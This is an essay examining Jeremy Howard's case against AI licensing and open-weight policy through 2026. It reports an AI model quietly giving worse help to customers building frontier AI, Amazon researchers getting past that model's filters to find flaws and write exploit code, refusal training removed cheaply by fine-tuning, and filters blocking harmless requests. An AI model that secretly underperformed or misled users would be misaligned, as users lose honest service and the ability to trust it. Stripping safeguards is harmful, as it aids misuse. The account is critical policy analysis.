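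Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends lasted, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips this decade. More encouragingly for Howard, it estimates that 100 days of Folding@Home's peak computing power would have been enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

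So volunteers can train useful models out of a regulator's sight, as Howard said, but not yet frontier ones. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold for regulation, about 200 times the computing used in the Covenant-72B run, and a rule like that can be enforced without monitoring home computers. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), such rules have appealed to governments because big data centres are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold would weaken with time, because better methods get more ability out of the same computing. They also accepted that if millions of people could ever train frontier models, governments might have to concentrate on how models are used and on defence, which is what Howard recommends.

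### Open weights and open-source software

"Models are just software", Howard writes, and people who copy software call it sharing, not proliferation. Most websites run on open-source software, which sceptics once thought was a crazy idea. He expects open models to be safer because more people can find and fix their faults, which is also why security experts distrust secrecy.

The comparison works well for finding faults, because outside researchers who have a model's weights can run any test they like without asking its developer. They can't read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code, but they can learn more than they could through a chat window.

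Faults in an open model can be harder to fix than faults in other open-source software. When volunteers repair a security hole in a web server, the people running it install the new version because the hole puts their own machines at risk. A developer can likewise publish a safer version of an open model, and most users may well switch. But if the fault is that the model helps people make weapons, someone who wants a weapon has good reason to keep the old copy. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A company that offers its model only as a service can quickly change it for every user or switch it off.

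Published hacking tools can't be recalled either, and societies have mostly put up with that. Whether they should put up with it for AI depends on how much harm a single copy could do. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because Howard's case against licensing assumes enormously powerful AI, and an irreversible release is most dangerous when AI is that powerful.

According to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), US courts have recognised source code as speech, but it is unclear whether model weights qualify. Vagle thinks any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections either way.

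### Leaks and concentration

Howard says that restriction is pointless because weights will leak, and also that it will concentrate power in a few hands. These claims contradict each other if both are taken at full strength, because leaks as wide as he predicts would leave hardly anyone shut out. His list of people who would end up with the full model starts with big companies, governments and organised crime, and goes on to anyone with a friend who has a copy and anyone who visits the right hidden website.

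A narrower version of Howard's argument is coherent. Restriction might keep models from people who obey the law while failing to stop people who are rich or unscrupulous enough to get around it. For example, a criminal gang would run stolen weights that a hospital wouldn't use. This outcome would leave the public worse off than either complete secrecy or complete openness.

How likely this is depends on how fast weights leak and how widely they spread, and Howard offers no evidence on either. The LLaMA weights leaked quickly, but Meta had already sent them to outside researchers, so the leak is weak evidence about models that never leave a company's own servers. If leaks are rare and slow, restriction does concentrate power, but it also keeps dangerous models from most criminals for a time, a benefit Howard doesn't acknowledge.

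The other way he describes of getting around the rules also weakens the claim that power would be concentrated. He estimates that any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford 100 million dollars to train its own model, and that hundreds could still afford it if the price passed a billion. Power would then be shared among hundreds of companies and most governments, which is far more than a handful of firms in California, though still far from everyone.

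### "We have time"

Howard urges governments not to hurry. "We have time", he writes, and cites an analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at under 1%.

They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for no more than people charge, which is a very demanding standard. They listed ten conditions for it, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. The conditions include cheap and capable robots, and no serious delay from war, pandemic or regulation. Multiplying ten moderate guesses will nearly always give a tiny number, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly. A model could also help somebody make a pathogen long before robots could do a plumber's job, so the figure wasn't a good guide to how long governments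 had to act.

Odds of under 1% also look far too low now, with 17 years left. AI could still fall short of their definition in 2043, but by December 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Howard didn't seem to rely on the odds fully even in 2023, since elsewhere in the essay he expects "increasingly fast cycles" of progress within months and years, and says there are no data for definite predictions.

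Howard's better argument for patience is that people learn as they wait, while a bad law that makes somebody rich can take decades to undo. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that hasty rules would lock in an early misunderstanding of the technology. But publishing the weights of a dangerous model is even harder to undo than a law, so the same caution is a reason not to release one too soon. The standards and reporting that Anderljung and colleagues wanted first are also a way to learn.

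Six weeks before the essay, Howard had taken a different position on timing and caution. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. (Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Arvind Narayanan studies the effects of AI on society.) They thought runaway AI was probably some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They argued that long before then, a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any of the harm people feared from a rogue machine. They were also suspicious of industry leaders who warned of disaster while proposing rules that would strengthen their own position.

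That suspicion runs through the July essay too, but the two pieces differ on whether the public can control AI. Lazar and colleagues accepted the precautionary principle, meaning that governments should act against serious risks before they have proof. They wrote that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", and asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wanted godlike AI. A majority that didn't want it would have to regulate development to stop companies from building it. In July Howard called the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective". His two co-authors may account for some of the difference, but he put his name to both positions and never explains how they fit together.

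## What has happened since 2023 to access, concentration and misuse

Neither the European Union nor the United States has required developers to get a licence to train an AI model, the kind of law Howard wrote his essay to prevent. A few companies control most of the strongest models anyway.

### The AI Act and SB 1047

The EU finished its AI Act in 2024. It excuses developers of open models from most of the paperwork that others must prepare for regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, which is close to the nutrition label Howard had asked for. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They don't need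 permission to train or release them, but the Commission can order a model off the market.

California's legislature passed a tougher bill that year, SB 1047, for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, or the state could have sued them.

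In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard objected that the bill treated releasing a model the same as deploying it. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, and deploying it means building it into a system people use. He argued, as in his essay, that a safety rule on release would in practice stop open models, while a rule on deployment would not affect them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected, much as Howard had, that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he also warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous, which is a reason to regulate more models. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Fortune (2024) reported that the federal Commerce Department saw no need yet to restrict open models.

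### Anthropic's limits on AI research

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that block work on hacking and dangerous biology.

The 319-page document that came with them also disclosed a hidden limit. If a customer asked for help building a frontier model, such as designing AI chips or pre-training software, Fable would give worse help without telling them. In the original wording, which Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it might do this by changing the customer's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or attaching a small fine-tuned add-on. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

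Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a filter would also work on people who ignored the terms.

Researchers were furious, above all about the secrecy. Critics feared that academics would no longer be able to measure the model's abilities properly, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic gave way on the secrecy the day after the launch. Fable now passes such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the customer. In an explanation quoted by Willison, the company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and catch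 fewer innocent requests. Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but it kept the restriction. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it didn't want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

Howard responded on 10 June with what he called an "easy solution" for slowing down AI that improves itself. The lab with the top-ranked model must agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else should have access to it. He wrote that "by definition" the frontier then doesn't advance, and nobody gains a dangerous lead in power. Anthropic was doing the reverse, using its best model for its own research while hindering others.

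Howard ends the thread, which Willison reposted, with a qualification. His rule is for labs that say they want a slowdown and also have the best model. He doesn't want to slow self-improving AI at all and would "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

Howard's charge of inconsistency is fair, because Anthropic said it was worried about the pace of AI while its own research was helping to set it. But his rule wouldn't stop the frontier from advancing. If a rival used the top model to build a better one, the rule would then apply to the rival while somebody else caught up. The rule would spread power more widely, which is probably what Howard cares about more.

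Anthropic could reply that most people shouldn't be trusted with frontier models. If everyone may use the best model to build a better one, careless developers get the same help as careful ones, and when models help to improve their successors, there could be little time to correct a mistake. This worry is serious, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic should be the one to decide. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski thinks the company's real error was to assume that the decision was its to make.

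### The US order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government used its export-control powers to bar every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's filters and used it to find flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it had also shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security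 company Luta. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

So the government had taken a leading model away from the public without any licensing law. A critic quoted by The Next Web (2026) called its actions "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) still said that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

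The episode supports Howard's warning about relying on a service, since hundreds of millions of people lost one overnight. It also shows why some governments prefer services to downloadable models, as no order could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 from people who had already downloaded it.

### The dispute over banning open weights

Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* says it scores near the top of industry tests and costs far less than its rivals. White House officials accused Moonshot of training its model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation.

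According to New York Times reporting described in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the administration considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the makers of Chinese open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, according to the same report.

Other companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Much of it resembles Howard's essay. It compares open models with open-source software, says outsiders can't see how closed models fail, and warns against leaving critical technology to a few providers. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them. Many signatories also stood to gain, because chip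 makers and cloud companies can make money from open models whoever builds them. A former Commerce Department official told the New York Times that the fight was mostly about money and market power.

OpenAI signed, despite its reported lobbying, but Anthropic didn't. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals. He wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

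Amodei's denial and the reports of lobbying can both be true if Anthropic was asking for those measures. But compulsory tests, like the risk assessments that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, could still keep the best models closed. Amodei replies that tests should determine how risky open models are, and that better training methods may make these models safer.

The administration shelved the harsher options. By early August it had a voluntary scheme for companies to submit closed models for review before release. Its terms don't restrict open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Meanwhile, Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that Beijing was considering its own export limits, which could cover open weights. American users' access to the best open models may therefore depend on the Chinese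 government as well as their own.

### Amodei's plan to block risky training

In November 2026 Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went beyond testing and proposed a law that would let government block risky training by frontier labs. The labs would also have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. A lab with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

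This is much closer to what Howard feared than anything in force. David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. In August he had attacked a similar idea as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which wouldn't adopt the same limits (Fortune, 2026).

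Sacks's two objections are hard to reconcile. A rule that slows the leading American labs but not Chinese ones would be an odd way for the American labs to protect themselves. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half or more of a four-month lead. The charge of regulatory capture makes more sense when applied to competition from smaller American companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that complex certification would require, and startups mostly don't.

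In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research on making AI more capable. That is a small step towards Howard's June rule, though Howard wanted the lab with the best model to abstain for as long as it led.

### Where the concentration came from

Cost explains much of the concentration of AI by December 2026, which happened without licensing. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in 2026 in the billions, many times Howard's guess for GPT-4. Konwinski also says universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own research.

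Companies also limit access by choice. Meta did more than any other American company to make open weights popular, but in April 2026 it released its first closed model, Muse Spark, though no law required it to. Anthropic likewise chose to withhold Mythos from the public.

Government rules have played some part. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which helps keep the frontier in the United States. But these controls apply to hardware, and the June order lasted less than three weeks.

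Nobody has tried licensing, so Howard's prediction that it would concentrate power remains untested. But events since 2023 show that blocking a licensing law isn't enough to keep power spread out. Companies that publish their models' weights have done more to spread it. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) calls open models the only counterweight to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI.

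The best open models come mainly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Google, OpenAI and the French company Mistral also publish some. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* cites an Epoch AI estimate from June 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on an index of general ability, and that the gap had been steady all year.

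Four months is a short lag, but running a model is harder than downloading it. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes. Just holding the weights would take about eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. A university or a company can rent those, but Howard used a single graphics chip to teach a model to write SQL.

### Measuring what an open release adds

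Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends on what attackers could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). (Both of Howard's co-authors from May 2023, Lazar and Narayanan, worked on it.) A researcher should:

1. say exactly who might do what harm;
2. establish how much of that harm already happens without open models;
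3. establish how well existing defences cope;
4. show what open models add;
5. ask how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

If a model helps someone write a fraudulent email, for instance, the test involves checking whether fraudsters were short of emails and whether spam filters would catch the new ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps, so there was too little evidence to tell how much risk open models added for most kinds of misuse.

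Anthropic used the same reasoning against the June order when it showed that Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report. The weakness of this reasoning is that each open release raises the level of help already available, so the next release always looks like a small addition. Over a long series of releases, these additions could add up to a level of help that nobody would have accepted in one step.

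Once a model's weights are public, its refusals add little protection, and what it can do without them matters more. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used a single graphics chip and spent less than $200 to fine-tune the largest Llama 2 chat model to stop refusing. The resulting model refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests.

OpenAI tested this before it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as good as they could make it at dangerous work in biology and hacking. They gave it web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained it on security puzzles to improve its hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. It was perhaps slightly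 better at biology than other open models. This was a much stronger test than asking a model for forbidden information, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and Kimi K3 is far more capable than gpt-oss.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pre-training may prevent misuse better than training a model to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biology that could help with weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still knew little of it after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering didn't harm their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with a good search tool might be able to supply what the filtering had removed.

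Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests of Mythos 5 give some idea of what a later open model could do. The testers mostly used an early version without safeguards, and anyone could remove the safeguards from an equally capable open model. In a chemical-weapons trial, seven chemists with doctorates who used the model did significantly better than three who had only the internet, though three is a very small comparison group. The model made arithmetic mistakes and gave invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Anthropic concluded that it could probably speed up a well-funded expert team developing a new biological weapon, but fell short of replacing the rare specialists such a team needs. The company found that judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

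An index of general ability can't show whether the four-month gap also holds for biology. If it does, an open model of similar ability would have been due by about October 2026.

### Giving defenders a head start

The industry letter argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This argument is strongest for software, where a company can release a fix within days of finding a flaw. Amodei doubts that it holds for biology, because he thinks a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Both could be right, in which case releasing a model openly may be tolerable if it is good at hacking but not if it is good at designing pathogens.

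Restricted release is meant to give defenders the model first. Anthropic has done this with Mythos since April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that its partners can find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. An open release would give both sides the model on the same day. But the head start lasts only until another model catches up. Kimi K3, which came close to American frontier models in general ability, appeared about three months after Mythos. Large software companies can repair a lot in that time, but a hospital running old equipment probably can't, and it is unlikely to be one of the partners.

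Everyone else has to work with the filters. When a reporter for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its launch, the filters moved him to the weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed that case, but it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Restricting access also depends on keeping the weights secret. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Howard predicted this kind of leak in 2023. A state that stole the weights would have little reason to share them, so the public would be no better off.
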